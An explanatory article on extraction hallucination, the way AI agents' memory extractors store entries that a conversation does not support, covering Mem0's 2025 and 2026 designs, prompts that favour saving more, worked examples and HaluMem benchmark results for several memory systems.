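# Extraction hallucination: how AI agents store false memories of conversations

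## What is an extraction hallucination?

An extraction hallucination is a record in an AI agent's long-term memory that the conversation behind it does not support. Many chatbots and other agents now use a language model to read the messages between the user and the assistant and write short notes, which the agent consults in later sessions. Sometimes a note contains something that nobody said or implied, even though no attacker has interfered. Researchers call any unfounded output of a language model a "hallucination", and in this case the output is stored in a database.

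Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* gives the illustrative case of an unnamed parent who asks a chatbot about the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in a child. Weeks later the parent asks for productivity advice, and the chatbot tailors it to attention difficulties that it attributes to the parent. The simplest mechanism would be a stored note that reads "User has ADHD". Google acknowledges similar mistakes in its own product. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) describes a model that takes the user for a heavy metal fan because of a receipt for concert tickets, which were a birthday present for a brother. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the model could wrongly infer that the user likes golf from hundreds of photographs of them at a golf course, when the user dislikes golf but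 has a son who plays. Google's examples show the same confusion of one person with another, but not necessarily a false memory, because the model may draw its conclusion afresh from the emails and photographs each time without saving it.

### Why agents keep notes

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. Any information about a user that it needs must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Context windows have grown, but Venkatachary notes that a user's emails and photographs alone often exceed the one million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Google's Gemini 3 by orders of magnitude. Developers therefore store memories outside the model. ChatGPT gained such a feature in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have since added one too.

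This memory is made up of memory entries, each of which may be a sentence or a triple of subject, relation and value. *NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a memory system and gives the example of a user who mentions having just moved to Toronto. The system saves the triple "user, lives_in, Toronto" with a confidence of 0.95. The extractor is the model call that proposes entries, the source conversation is the set of messages it works from, and the memory store is the database that holds the entries. Users seldom ask for an entry to be saved. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had written about volunteers who donated their data. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the entries.

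*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, describes memory as a chain of operations. From a dialogue $D$, the system extracts entries ($E$) and updates the store ($U$), which gives the memory $M = U(E(D))$. When a question $q$ arrives, the system retrieves the relevant entries, $R(M, q)$, and a language model uses them to produce the answer $y = A(R(M, q), q)$. If the answer gets the user's job title wrong, the extractor may have invented the title, the update may have failed after a promotion, retrieval may have fetched the wrong entry, or the model may have ignored a correct one. Only the first of these is an extraction hallucination, because it occurs in $E$. A score for the final answer cannot distinguish between the four causes.

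### When an entry counts as supported

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the most exact test. They break an entry into its "semantic obligations", which are all the claims, relations and qualifications that must hold for the entry to hold. The entry is supported only if the earlier conversation supports all of them. One of their examples is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversation has to establish the move, the job, and that the job was the reason for the move. If the user only mentioned the move one week and the job the next, the conversation doesn't establish the reason.

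Only messages sent before an entry was written can support it. If an extractor records a planned move as a completed one, the entry is unsupported when written, even if the user does move a month later. Older entries do not count as independent evidence, since they derive from the same history. Any earlier message can support an entry, including one that the entry does not cite. This matters because an entry's provenance, its link to the messages that supposedly support it, is often incomplete. In Liu and Zhao's audit, a wider search of the history found support for about 60% of the entries whose own citations were insufficient.

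How much inference to allow is harder to settle. Dash and colleagues had the model GPT-4o grade each ChatGPT entry against the user's history on a five-step scale. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When a user asked for cheap meals that give more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he wants to improve his energy through diet, and GPT-4o accepted this as an inference. "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o marked as weakly supported. The guess is natural, but people also ask on behalf of friends. The share of faulty entries in this sample is 4% if only unsupported entries count, or 9% if weakly supported ones count too. Even 4% may be too high, because some entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

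### The forms it takes

In the simplest form, the extractor invents a fact. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of an entry "User is a senior PM at Google" from a conversation that never mentioned the user's job. Other false entries start from something the user said. For example, a user mentions stress at work, and the extractor stores "User has anxiety disorder". Ha and colleagues call an entry a spurious inference if any statement in the conversation, however distant, could have prompted it, and a fabrication otherwise.

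An altered detail distorts something the user did say. In another of their examples, a user reports a shellfish allergy, stresses that it is more than a sensitivity, and mentions carrying an EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. The entry reads "User is mildly sensitive to shellfish." An agent planning a dinner from this entry would know that shellfish is a problem for the user, but not that it could cause a severe reaction.

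Misattribution assigns a statement or trait to the wrong person, as in the case of the child with ADHD. The system can also store the assistant's own words as facts about the user. In an example from *HaluMem*, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive, the user's reply names Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. People can also be mixed up later, during retrieval. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) reports an experiment with a single memory store built from ten test conversations. In three of them, a speaker had the same name as someone in another conversation. For questions about those speakers, 54% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Each of those facts could have been stored accurately, since the error was in retrieving it for the wrong question.

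Two further forms, the lost qualification and the composition error, occur together in an unedited entry that Liu and Zhao found. The entry concerns Sharon Brown, a fictional user in the *HaluMem* data. In the conversation, she aspires to establish a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. According to the entry, she is actively building the academy and her network supports that effort. The entry loses a qualification by presenting her plan as something she is already doing. It also contains a composition error, because the extractor joined separately supported facts into a claim that does not appear in the conversation. Lost qualifications often concern time. Another *HaluMem* user tells the assistant that a new fascination with parrots has led to second thoughts about an earlier dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". The dislike comes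 from the conversation, but the entry omits that it is over.

### Omissions and outdated entries

Omission is a different fault from hallucination. If a user says "I'm vegetarian" and the agent stores nothing about diet, it lacks a fact but has not stored a false one. *MEMOIR* (2026) applies the same principle in its checking prompt, which compares a digest with the older entries it condenses. The digest may leave details out, but the entries must support everything in it.

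The distinction matters when counting errors because omissions are far more common. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) attributes the difference to compression, which is always part of building a memory, whereas a corrupted or hallucinated entry requires the system to write something wrong. When the developers tested their own system, omission was the error in 8.08% of memory updates and hallucination in 0.01%, as judged by the small model GPT-4o-mini. Those rates probably understate the system's errors, but if omissions are anywhere near as dominant elsewhere, a score that combines the two will mostly measure omissions. The remedies also conflict, because an extractor that saves more will miss less but have more opportunities to save something false.

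The distinction between an omission and an unsupported claim is less clear within a single entry. Dropping "aspires" from Sharon Brown's plan omits a word, but it also changes the claim, so the entry is unsupported.

Outdated entries are also a separate problem. Ha and colleagues describe a user who lives in Berlin and later reports a move to Amsterdam, while the store still lists Berlin. The extractor wrote a supported entry, but the updating step failed to replace it. An entry can also become outdated without any step failing. A Hindustan Times article gives the hypothetical example of a user who told a chatbot about marathon training, then tore a knee ligament and never mentioned it, so the conversations contained nothing that could have corrected the entry.

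### Support is not the same as truth

Studies of language models distinguish faithfulness (agreement with a given source) from factuality (agreement with the world). *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of faithfulness to agents. It defines a hallucinated action as one that results from fabricated or misperceived information in the agent's context, such as clicking a button that does not exist, and treats these actions as a subset of wrong actions.

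A memory entry can be true and still be an extraction hallucination. Suppose the user in the invented job example really is a senior product manager at Google. The entry is then true, but the extractor had no grounds for it and could have written the same thing about a nurse. The entry's provenance can't point to any message, so nobody can confirm it by going back to the conversation. An entry can also be false without being an extraction hallucination, as when it correctly records what a user said about their blood type but the user misremembered it.

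Faithfulness to the conversation is a weaker standard than truth for a user who wants correct advice, but it is the one researchers can apply, because they can compare a memory entry with the conversation and usually can't check it against the user's life. In *HaluMem*, the users and their biographies are synthetic, so there are no real lives to check.

### Neighbouring problems and competing names

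Extraction hallucination differs from three related problems. A model can hallucinate in its final answer even when every stored memory is correct. *TASK Memory* (2026) uses the term "use-time memory hallucination" for cases where the model ignores or misapplies a correct entry. Memory poisoning requires an attacker, who in *Is it my preference?* (2026) exploits an agent's uncertainty about whose preference it is recording. Chatbots can also induce false memories in people, but these are in human memory rather than a database and are a subject for psychology.

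There is no settled term for the agent's side of the problem. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses "memorization hallucinations" and attributes them to misplaced trust. The agent "implicitly assumes its memory to be accurate and reliable" and acts on it without validation. The survey's two types are memory retrieval hallucinations and memory update hallucinations. Updating here means revising and removing existing content, so a newly written false entry has no type of its own. The survey instead lists "inaccurate information writing" as one of four causes.

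Chen and colleagues attribute the fault to the memory itself. Their term "memory hallucination" covers errors in storing, updating or retrieving information, such as fabricated or outdated memories, unresolved conflicts and incorrect retrievals. They cite earlier work on the phenomenon, but they gave extraction its own label and test. Elsewhere in the paper they also count missing information as memory hallucination, though their scoring separates omissions, measured as "memory integrity", from falsehoods, measured as "memory accuracy". Several of the authors work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, one of the systems the benchmark ranks. This is a reason to treat the ranking with caution, but it has little bearing on the definitions.

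The classification scheme can also affect the findings. Ha and colleagues studied cases in which a system answered a question that the conversation left open, and they traced 97.7% of these errors to the writing of memory. Under their procedure, annotators first check whether any stored entry, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have led to the answer, and they consider retrieval only if none could. But anything a system retrieves is a stored entry, so a retrieval error would usually pass the first check and count as a writing error. A human check confirmed 93% of the detailed labels, which suggests that the annotators applied the scheme consistently, but it does not show that a different order of questions would have attributed nearly all of the errors to the extractor.

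## How does turning conversation into records add things nobody said?

Mem0 is an open-source memory layer that developers attach to chatbots and other agents. Its developers have published two quite different designs, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Neither design checks a new entry against the conversation before saving it.

### Mem0's 2025 design

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a pipeline with an extraction phase and an update phase. Extraction starts when a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. The system assembles a prompt:

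$$P = (S, \{m_{t-m}, \dots, m_{t-2}\}, m_{t-1}, m_t)$$

Here $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the new pair, the messages in braces are recent earlier ones (the developers set $m$ to 10), and $S$ is a summary of the whole conversation that a separate process refreshes periodically. A language model $\phi$ reads the prompt and returns candidate facts, $\phi(P) = \{\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n\}$. The candidates should come only from the new pair; the rest is background. The summary is a weak point because it already condenses the conversation. If it contains an error, the extractor can correct it only when the relevant message is still among the recent ones.

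In the update phase, the system searches the store for the ten entries closest in meaning to each candidate by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other. The model then receives the candidate and these entries and picks one of four operations. ADD saves the candidate as a new entry, UPDATE adds information to an existing entry, DELETE removes an entry that the candidate contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged. The developers used GPT-4o-mini for all of these calls.

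The update phase keeps the store consistent with itself but not necessarily with the conversation, because the model that picks the operation is given the candidate and the similar entries but not the messages. If the extractor invents a job title and the store contains nothing about jobs, the model treats the title as new information and adds it.

A false candidate can also damage correct entries. In the published pseudocode, UPDATE replaces an old entry only if the new fact has more "information content". The pseudocode doesn't define how to measure this, but an invented detail could easily raise a candidate's score. DELETE removes whatever the candidate contradicts, so a false candidate can remove a true entry. As written, the DELETE branch doesn't save the candidate either.

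Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores memories as a graph, with people, places and other entities as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. For each possible pair of entities, a model decides whether they have a meaningful relationship and, if so, labels it with a term such as "lives_in" or "prefers". The developers designed the prompts to make the model reason about implicit information as well as explicit statements. Some edges will therefore go beyond what the user said, and whether the conversation supports them depends on how far the model's inferences go.

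### The redesign of April 2026

The release notes in Mem0's *SDK & Tools* show that the new design arrived in version 2.0.0 of the Python package, released on 14 April 2026. According to *Open Source*, Mem0's migration guide for developers, the system now retrieves ten related entries, and a single model call extracts all the new facts from the conversation. Ordinary code then computes embeddings, discards exact duplicates, saves the rest, and links entries that mention the same names. No model decides whether to update or delete anything.

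An independent code review, also titled *Mem0*, confirms this for the code as of 30 May 2026. The repository still contained the old update prompt, but the function that saves memories no longer used it. The reviewer maintains a rival approach to storing knowledge and compares it with Mem0's, but anyone can check this claim in the public code.

*Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains why Mem0 changed its design. Under the old design, overwriting sometimes erased important information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new design keeps both cities, so the agent can work out what "your old neighborhood" means.

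A false candidate can therefore no longer erase a true entry, but a false entry now stays until someone deletes it directly, because later true facts no longer erase it either. The duplicate filter does not help much here, since it compares hashes (short fingerprints of the text) and only catches identical wording. It would let the system save two differently worded versions of the same false claim.

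The redesign also changed how Mem0 treats facts generated by the agent, which its documentation describes as "often ignored" before the change and stored "with equal weight" after it. In the company's example, an assistant says it has booked the user's flight for March 3, and the old system would often have failed to record this. Mem0 reports that its score on the LongMemEval benchmark's questions about what the assistant said rose from 46.4 to 98.2. These are the company's own results for its hosted product, but the shortcoming was real, since users expect an agent to remember what it told them. The drawback is that the extractor now draws on much more text written by a language model, including suggestions, guesses and mistakes.

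According to the *Mem0* review, the extractor's prompt contains a summary, recent messages, recently extracted memories, existing memories, the new messages, two dates and any instructions from the developer. Only the new messages should produce entries, but the model receives everything as text and has to keep the parts separate by following instructions. It may therefore record old entries again as new ones. The review also notes that the saved record does not identify the passage that led to an entry, so a developer who finds a strange entry cannot trace it to a sentence.

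### Why an extractor writes rather than copies

MemoryPlugin's *Smart Extraction*, a guide by another developer of memory software, gives the example of a user who, while arranging a delivery, mentions having moved to Berlin in March. The ideal entry is "User moved to Berlin in March 2026." The user typed neither "User" nor "2026", but both additions are correct, and the year comes from the date of the message. Both are also necessary, because an extractor that could only copy would save "I moved to Berlin in March", and a year later nobody could tell who had moved or which March it was.

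A language model writes a record piece by piece, choosing each piece according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Often the conversation determines the choice. When it doesn't, the model usually still writes something, and tends to choose what is typical in the text it learned from. The finished record looks the same either way, so "2026" could be a year worked out from the date of the message or a guess.

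Researchers on automatic summarisation found this problem years before agents had memories. Extractive systems copy whole sentences from a document, so they cannot invent a statement, although they can remove one from its context. Abstractive systems write new sentences, which sometimes include claims that the document doesn't make. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2018) estimated that nearly 30% of the outputs of one leading system contained fabricated facts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reported that human reviewers found unsupported content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries of BBC articles they checked.

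Those percentages are a poor guide to current extractors. The models were far weaker, and the training summaries in the BBC data often contained facts missing from the articles, so the models had effectively learned to add things. But the same cause applies to memory extractors, which are also abstractive systems. Extractors also have a harder task, because the reader of a news summary can usually open the article, whereas an agent often has only the entry. The entry has to make sense alone, so developers ask the extractor to replace pronouns, convert dates and join fragments.

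### One conversation and two sets of entries

An invented conversation of eight messages, set on Wednesday 6 May 2026, illustrates these operations. A user named Nadia says that her sister Leila and her flatmate Rosa came to dinner last week, and adds, "She's just found out she has coeliac disease." The assistant replies that gluten-free cooking is easy to learn. Nadia says that she might take a cookery course in the autumn, and the assistant suggests an evening course at a school named Northside. Nadia answers, "Sounds nice," and then says that she has a job interview in Leeds on Friday. The assistant offers to look up trains. Nadia instead asks for a gluten-free soup recipe for six people, and the assistant supplies one.

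| Operation | Supported entry | Unsupported entry |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun | Either Nadia's sister Leila or her flatmate Rosa has just found out that she has coeliac disease. | Nadia's sister Leila has coeliac disease. |
| Convert a date | Leila and Rosa came to dinner in the week of 27 April 2026. | Leila and Rosa came to dinner on 29 April 2026. |
| Pick a speaker | The assistant suggested an evening course at Northside. | Nadia wants to study at Northside. |
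| Compress | Nadia might take a cookery course in the autumn. | Nadia is taking a cookery course in the autumn. |
| Join facts | Two separate entries, one about the illness and one about the possible course. | Nadia is learning to cook because her sister has coeliac disease. |
| Fill a field | user, has_interview_in, Leeds | user, lives_in, Leeds |

Every entry in the right-hand column is plausible, and some may be true. Most are shorter or more definite than the supported version, which makes them look like better notes.

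Suppose the store already contains "Nadia lives in York" from an earlier session, and the extractor proposes "Nadia lives in Leeds". In Mem0's 2025 design, the search finds the York entry, and the model detects a contradiction and picks DELETE. The model's input doesn't mention an interview. In the 2026 design, both entries remain, and the system relies on retrieval to rank them. According to Mem0's guide, the most relevant, current information will surface first, but here the more current entry is the false one.

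### Where each operation goes wrong

Pronouns cause trouble when the conversation doesn't make clear who they refer to. The extraction prompt in *MemCode* (2026), which describes another memory system, tells the model to replace "I", "you" and "he" with actual names. *meme 0.7.0*, a published code library, prohibits all pronouns. A model following such a rule has to name somebody when it records Nadia's message. It can write "either Leila or Rosa", but a single name makes a tidier fact, and if the model writes just one, the record no longer shows that the message was ambiguous.

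Sometimes the name is not in the text the model receives. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ActMem*, define extraction one turn at a time:

$$\mathcal{F}_t = \text{LLM}(p_{\text{ext}}, u_t, a_t)$$

The formula as written gives the model only the extraction prompt, one user message and one reply. The model must also replace pronouns with explicit names. If Nadia had mentioned Leila three turns before writing "she", the model would have no way to know who "she" was. Mem0's summary and recent messages reduce this risk, but they also give the model more names to choose from.

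To record a relative date as a calendar date, an agent has to choose a starting point and a level of precision. *MemCode* asks for "exact dates/times" in place of phrases such as "last week", but "last week" covers seven days. The unsupported entry in the table records it as the date exactly seven days earlier. MemoryPlugin's example of good practice avoids this by recording a trip to Paris as "the week of May 15, 2023".

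An extractor could misdate events when a developer imports old conversations. MemoryPlugin reports that Mem0's extractor must work out dates relative to the day of the conversation, but the prompt also contains the current date, according to the *Mem0* review. If the model used the current date instead, it would record a 2023 holiday as happening in 2026.

Mem0's 2025 design seems to have left at least some of these conversions until it answered a question. The question-answering prompt that Chhikara and colleagues used includes an example in which a memory dated 4 May 2022 mentions going to India "last year", meaning the trip was in 2021. A mistake at that stage affects only one answer, and the original phrase is still stored for the next attempt. If the extractor makes the same mistake when writing the entry, every later answer that uses the entry starts from the wrong date.

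Some extractors omit dates. When Chhikara and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory, most of its entries lacked timestamps even though the prompt explicitly asked for them, and a judging model accepted only about 22% of its answers to questions about time. Omitting a date is not hallucination, but the result shows that asking for dates is not enough to get them.

Speakers are easy to confuse because an entry usually turns a remark into a plain statement. This is how the assistant's mention of Mark became a fact about the user's friends in the *HaluMem* example. *MemReader* (2026), a paper on models trained for extraction, includes a prompt meant to prevent this by allowing the assistant's statements into memory only if the user "acknowledged or responded to" them. Nadia's "Sounds nice" passes that test because it responds to the suggestion of Northside, though she may have just been politely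 changing the subject.

Mem0 labels each entry with the speaker who made the statement. The extractor produced this label by 30 May 2026, but Mem0's release notes show that search results did not include it until version 2.0.8, on 24 June. Before then, an agent that read its memories through search had to infer the speaker from the entry's wording. In version 2.0.17, Mem0 added separate extraction instructions for memories that belong to the agent.

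Even an entry with a correct label can claim more than the conversation supports. In Mem0's flight example, the conversation supports "The assistant said that it had booked a flight for March 3." It supports "The user has a flight on March 3" only if the booking went through. An assistant can announce a booking after the airline's website has returned an error, and an extractor that receives only the messages cannot detect the failure.

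Compression removes words, and losing even a small word can change a sentence's meaning considerably. In the test by Chhikara and colleagues, the average conversation had about 26,000 tokens and Mem0's entries for it had about 7,000. Most of what disappears at that ratio is harmless, such as greetings and repetition. But "might" can disappear too, and the sentence about Nadia's cookery course reads well without it. Sharon Brown's sports academy in the *HaluMem* data is a real case of the same loss.

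Joining facts can add a connection that the user never stated. *MemCode* instructs the model to combine fragmented sentences into "one complete fact". MemoryPlugin reports that Mem0's current prompt also favours rich entries over minimal ones, such as a single record that a user switched from almond milk to oat milk after developing an almond sensitivity. That record is better than three fragments if the user gave the sensitivity as the reason for the switch, or at least made the order of events clear. If the user only mentioned the two facts on different days, the extractor added the word "after".

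The developers of ActMem ask a model to find causes among stored facts, and they call its tendency to see causes everywhere "causal hallucination". Their filter uses an older language model, GPT-2 Large, to measure how much one fact $f_i$ helps to predict another fact $f_j$:

$$S_{\text{PMI}}(f_i, f_j) = \mathcal{L}(f_j \mid T_{\text{uncond}}) - \mathcal{L}(f_j \mid T_{\text{cond}})$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns a sentence a low probability. $T_{\text{cond}}$ presents $f_j$ after $f_i$ and the words "As a result", while $T_{\text{uncond}}$ presents $f_j$ after a neutral phrase. The system keeps a causal link only if $f_j$ is sufficiently more probable after $f_i$ than after the neutral phrase. This should remove absurd links, but it tests whether a connection is plausible in general, not whether the user made it. A sister's coeliac disease probably makes a cookery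 course more likely, so the false link in Nadia's case could well pass the filter.

Requiring facts to fit set fields can also add claims nobody made. Mem0 writes ordinary sentences, which can include a "might" or an "either", whereas *NeuSymMS* requires a subject, a relation, a value and a confidence score for every fact. Its developers regard the model as a parser that only converts text into this form, and they expect this to limit hallucination, but their own worked example includes an unsupported fact. A user mentions having just started a new job at Google in Mountain View. The extractor correctly returns "user, works_at, Google", but it also returns "user, lives_in, Mountain View". The user gave only the location of the job and may commute from elsewhere.

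The store in this example already contains "user, lives_in, Menlo Park", a town a short drive from Mountain View. NeuSymMS allows only one current value for "lives_in" and keeps the latest, so its fixed rules retract Menlo Park and save Mountain View as a long-term fact. The developers present this as a successful demonstration of belief revision. The system keeps retracted facts in an inactive state, so an administrator could restore Menlo Park, but only after someone noticed that it had been replaced.

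The extractor probably adds the home because the sentence contains a place and the format has an obvious slot for places. The confidence score gives little protection, because the system discards only facts scored below 0.3. The extractor gives the unsupported home 0.85, close to the 0.9 it gives the user's knowledge of Python, which the user stated outright. The example comes from a description of the design, and the developers have not yet published a quantitative evaluation, so it shows that they accept this kind of inference but not how often their system makes it.

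### The pressure to write more

The extractor also has instructions about how much to write. MemoryPlugin, which competes with Mem0 and saves nothing from conversations automatically, reports that Mem0's prompt instructs the model to extract when it is uncertain. According to MemoryPlugin, the prompt also says that a conversation of ten or more messages should typically produce five to fifteen memories of roughly 15 to 80 words each, and that a model that has found fewer than three should reread the conversation before finishing.

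This account of the prompt is second-hand, but *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) partly confirms it. The paper prints an extraction prompt called "Mem0 additive", which includes the sentence "When in doubt, retain meaningful information". That version, apparently adapted for the study, also sets a maximum of 16 items and forbids the model to "fabricate or infer unsupported attributes". The two accounts differ in wording and numbers, so the exact prompt Mem0's extractor receives remains uncertain, but both describe a preference for saving information when in doubt.

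There is a reasonable motive for the preference. According to MemoryPlugin, models tend to extract thoroughly from the first topic in a conversation and neglect the rest, and giving them an expected number of memories counteracts this. The general argument is that a redundant entry does less harm than a missing one, because a later step can remove a duplicate but nothing can recover a fact that was never saved. That argument leaves out invented facts, which the later step will keep because they duplicate nothing. A target number can also lead to false entries when a long conversation contains little of lasting interest. Ten messages about a programming error may reveal only one fact about the user, and a model told to expect five may turn passing remarks into facts.

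Other prompts push in the same direction. The prompt in MenteDB, a memory database, instructs the model to extract every specific detail, "even if it seems minor". The prompt in *MemReader* calls for what the user "would plausibly remember", puts completeness and fidelity ahead of conciseness, and requires a closing summary of the memories in 120 to 200 words. A memory can be plausible without being supported by the conversation, and a short conversation may not contain enough to fill the summary. MemGuard, the system built by Ha and colleagues, runs a second extraction with the model as an "auditor", but only to find facts that the first pass missed. The prompt tells the model to skip unverified inferences of its own but gives it no way to remove those already added in the first pass.

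Other prompts restrict what the model extracts. The prompt in *PSD* (2026) sets a maximum of five memories per conversation segment, recommends three or four, and allows an empty list if nothing valuable was said. Mem0's *Custom instructions* likewise advises developers to keep prompts narrow, because broad ones let unrelated facts into the store. A low limit probably leads to fewer guesses but more omissions. Prompts alone can't show how large either effect is, because they contain the developers' instructions and not the models' output.

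Benchmarks reinforce the preference for saving more. The LOCOMO benchmark originally included questions that the conversation could not answer, to test whether a system would recognise this. Chhikara and colleagues left those questions out when they tested Mem0 because the benchmark provided no reference answers for them. On the remaining questions, a system loses points when it has failed to save a fact, but a false entry lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong answer.

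Developers also want agents to draw conclusions. Mem0 describes a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. A simple system stores eight orders, but the company argues that a good one should have worked out that this person loves Thai food. Eight orders are decent evidence of a Friday habit but weaker evidence that the user loves the food, since they may be ordering for a partner or living next door to the restaurant. The company wants its system to detect behavioural patterns next, which will make it more important to distinguish inference from invention.

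### Writing before anyone knows the question

Much of this pressure comes from timing. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises extraction from summaries as "ahead-of-time", because the system decides what to keep before it knows what it will need. In an example from ActMem, which shares several of those authors, a user mentions a puppy that is teething and chewing on everything. Later the user asks where to buy sago palms, which are highly toxic to dogs. Nothing in the first conversation suggests that houseplants will matter. If the extractor saves only "User has a puppy", the agent loses the fact that the puppy is chewing on everything, which makes the danger acute.

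An extractor can save everything, or it can write entries general enough to serve many future questions. The second approach encourages it to turn events into traits. For example, Nadia asked for one gluten-free soup recipe, and the conversation suggests that she was cooking for somebody else. The entry "Nadia asked for a gluten-free soup recipe on 6 May 2026" is supported, but it helps with few later requests. "Nadia follows a gluten-free diet" would affect every restaurant and recipe the agent recommends to her. In a real case, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for similar bands.

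A model that reads the original conversation after the question arrives does not have to guess what will matter. When Chhikara and colleagues supplied the whole conversation with every question, the judging model accepted 72.9% of the answers, against 66.9% for Mem0. But the slowest 5% of responses took 17 seconds or more, compared with 1.4 seconds for Mem0, and the gap would widen as conversations grow. Developers accept the risks of early extraction largely because it is faster and cheaper.

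### The comparison with human memory

People also add things when they remember. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which English participants read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and later reproduced it from memory. They shortened the story, dropped parts that made little sense to them and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so that canoes became boats and hunting seals became fishing. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct an experience rather than retrieve a fixed copy of it, and that they do so using schemas, the organised knowledge built up from earlier experience.

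Extraction models can fill gaps with general knowledge, much as Bartlett's readers did. A reader in Cambridge expects boats, and a model's training text describes many people who live near their work. Both produce a version that is more ordinary than the original, and neither marks the parts that came from general knowledge. Bartlett's account therefore suggests that false entries should mostly be typical, like a home in Mountain View, which also makes them hard to spot.

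The comparison is weaker as an explanation of the cause. Bartlett's participants no longer had the story in front of them, but an extractor usually has the messages in its prompt when it writes, so its errors are closer to careless note-taking than to forgetting. It also follows a developer's instructions about length, format and number of entries, while Bartlett's participants had no minimum number of facts to produce.

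People reconstruct an event each time they recall it, and Bartlett found that a participant's version could change from one telling to the next. An extractor reconstructs the conversation once, and the database then returns the same words every time. This consistency can make a false entry look more reliable than a human memory. But it also lets anyone compare the entry with the original messages, if the developer has kept them. Bartlett could make this comparison for his participants, who could not make it themselves.

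## How often do tested memory systems store false entries?

In *HaluMem*, Chen and colleagues compare saved entries with the original conversations for four memory products, one of them in two versions. They feed every system the same dialogues and have GPT-4o judge each saved entry. No system scored above 62% for accuracy. The judge gives half marks and probably reads only part of the conversation, so a score of 62% doesn't mean that 38% of the entries were invented.

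### How the benchmark works

Chen and colleagues wrote profiles for 20 invented users, covering their jobs, health, relationships and tastes. They planned how each user's life would change over ten to twenty years, turned the changes into dated events, and listed the "memory points" that a good system should save from each event. Language models then wrote the dialogues around these points. For example, one memory point for Martin Mark, a director at Huaxin Consulting, is that he is considering a career change because his job affects his mental health.

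The data contain 1,387 sessions, 14,948 memory points and 3,467 questions. About 61% of the memory points describe lasting traits of the user, 30% describe events and 9% describe relationships. A system should ignore 2,648 of the points, called distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, such as the supportive friend Mark in the earlier example. Eight annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.70% of the memory points and questions correct.

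The data comes in two versions. HaluMem-Medium has about 160,000 tokens of dialogue per user. HaluMem-Long has the same memory points and questions, but adds irrelevant exchanges about subjects such as Thomas Edison, bleach and geometry, bringing each user's history to about a million tokens.

After each session, the testers retrieve the entries that the system has just written and calculate four main scores:

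$$\text{Recall} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}} \qquad \text{Memory accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{extract}}} s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}$$

$$\text{Target precision} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M_T} s_j}{|M_T|} \qquad \text{False memory resistance} = \frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$$

Recall is the share of the expected memory points that the system captured. Memory accuracy is the average mark $s_j$ over all the entries it saved. Target precision is the same average over only $M_T$, the entries that correspond to annotated points. False memory resistance is the share of the $N_D$ distractors that the system ignored. Memory accuracy comes closest to measuring the rate of extraction hallucination, and false memory resistance measures one kind of misattribution.

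### Results for the five systems

Each cell below gives the percentage score on HaluMem-Medium first and HaluMem-Long second. Chen and colleagues also tested Zep, but it had no function for listing the entries from one session, so it has no extraction scores.

| System | Entries saved | Recall | Memory accuracy | Target precision | Distractors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 16,291 / 2,433 | 42.91 / 3.23 | 60.86 / 46.01 | 86.26 / 88.01 | 56.80 / 87.65 |
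| Mem0-Graph | 16,230 / 1,866 | 43.28 / 2.24 | 61.86 / 41.26 | 87.20 / 87.32 | 55.70 / 88.36 |
| Memobase | 17,081 / 11,795 | 14.55 / 6.18 | 32.29 / 25.61 | 92.24 / 88.56 | 80.78 / 85.39 |
| MemOS | 71,793 / 99,462 | 74.07 / 81.90 | 59.55 / 43.77 | 86.25 / 82.32 | 44.94 / 28.85 |
| Supermemory | 22,551 / 77,134 | 41.53 / 53.02 | 60.83 / 29.71 | 90.32 / 85.82 | 51.77 / 36.86 |

On the Medium version, four of the five systems had almost the same memory accuracy, between 59.55% and 61.86%, although MemOS saved more than four times as many entries as Mem0. Memobase's accuracy was much lower, at 32.29%.

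Accuracy fell for every system on the Long version. Supermemory saved more than three times as many entries there, and its accuracy halved. The cause is unclear, because the inserted text would support an entry such as "The user asked about Thomas Edison." Supermemory may have drawn further conclusions from these exchanges, such as that the user is interested in inventors, or the judge may not have treated the inserted text as evidence. The published scores fit either explanation.

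Mem0, by contrast, nearly stopped saving anything, and its recall fell from 42.91% to 3.23%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to difficulty with irrelevant information, but with the same inserted text, MemOS and Supermemory captured more of the annotated facts than before. A drop this steep could also come from a technical limit in the product or from the test setup.

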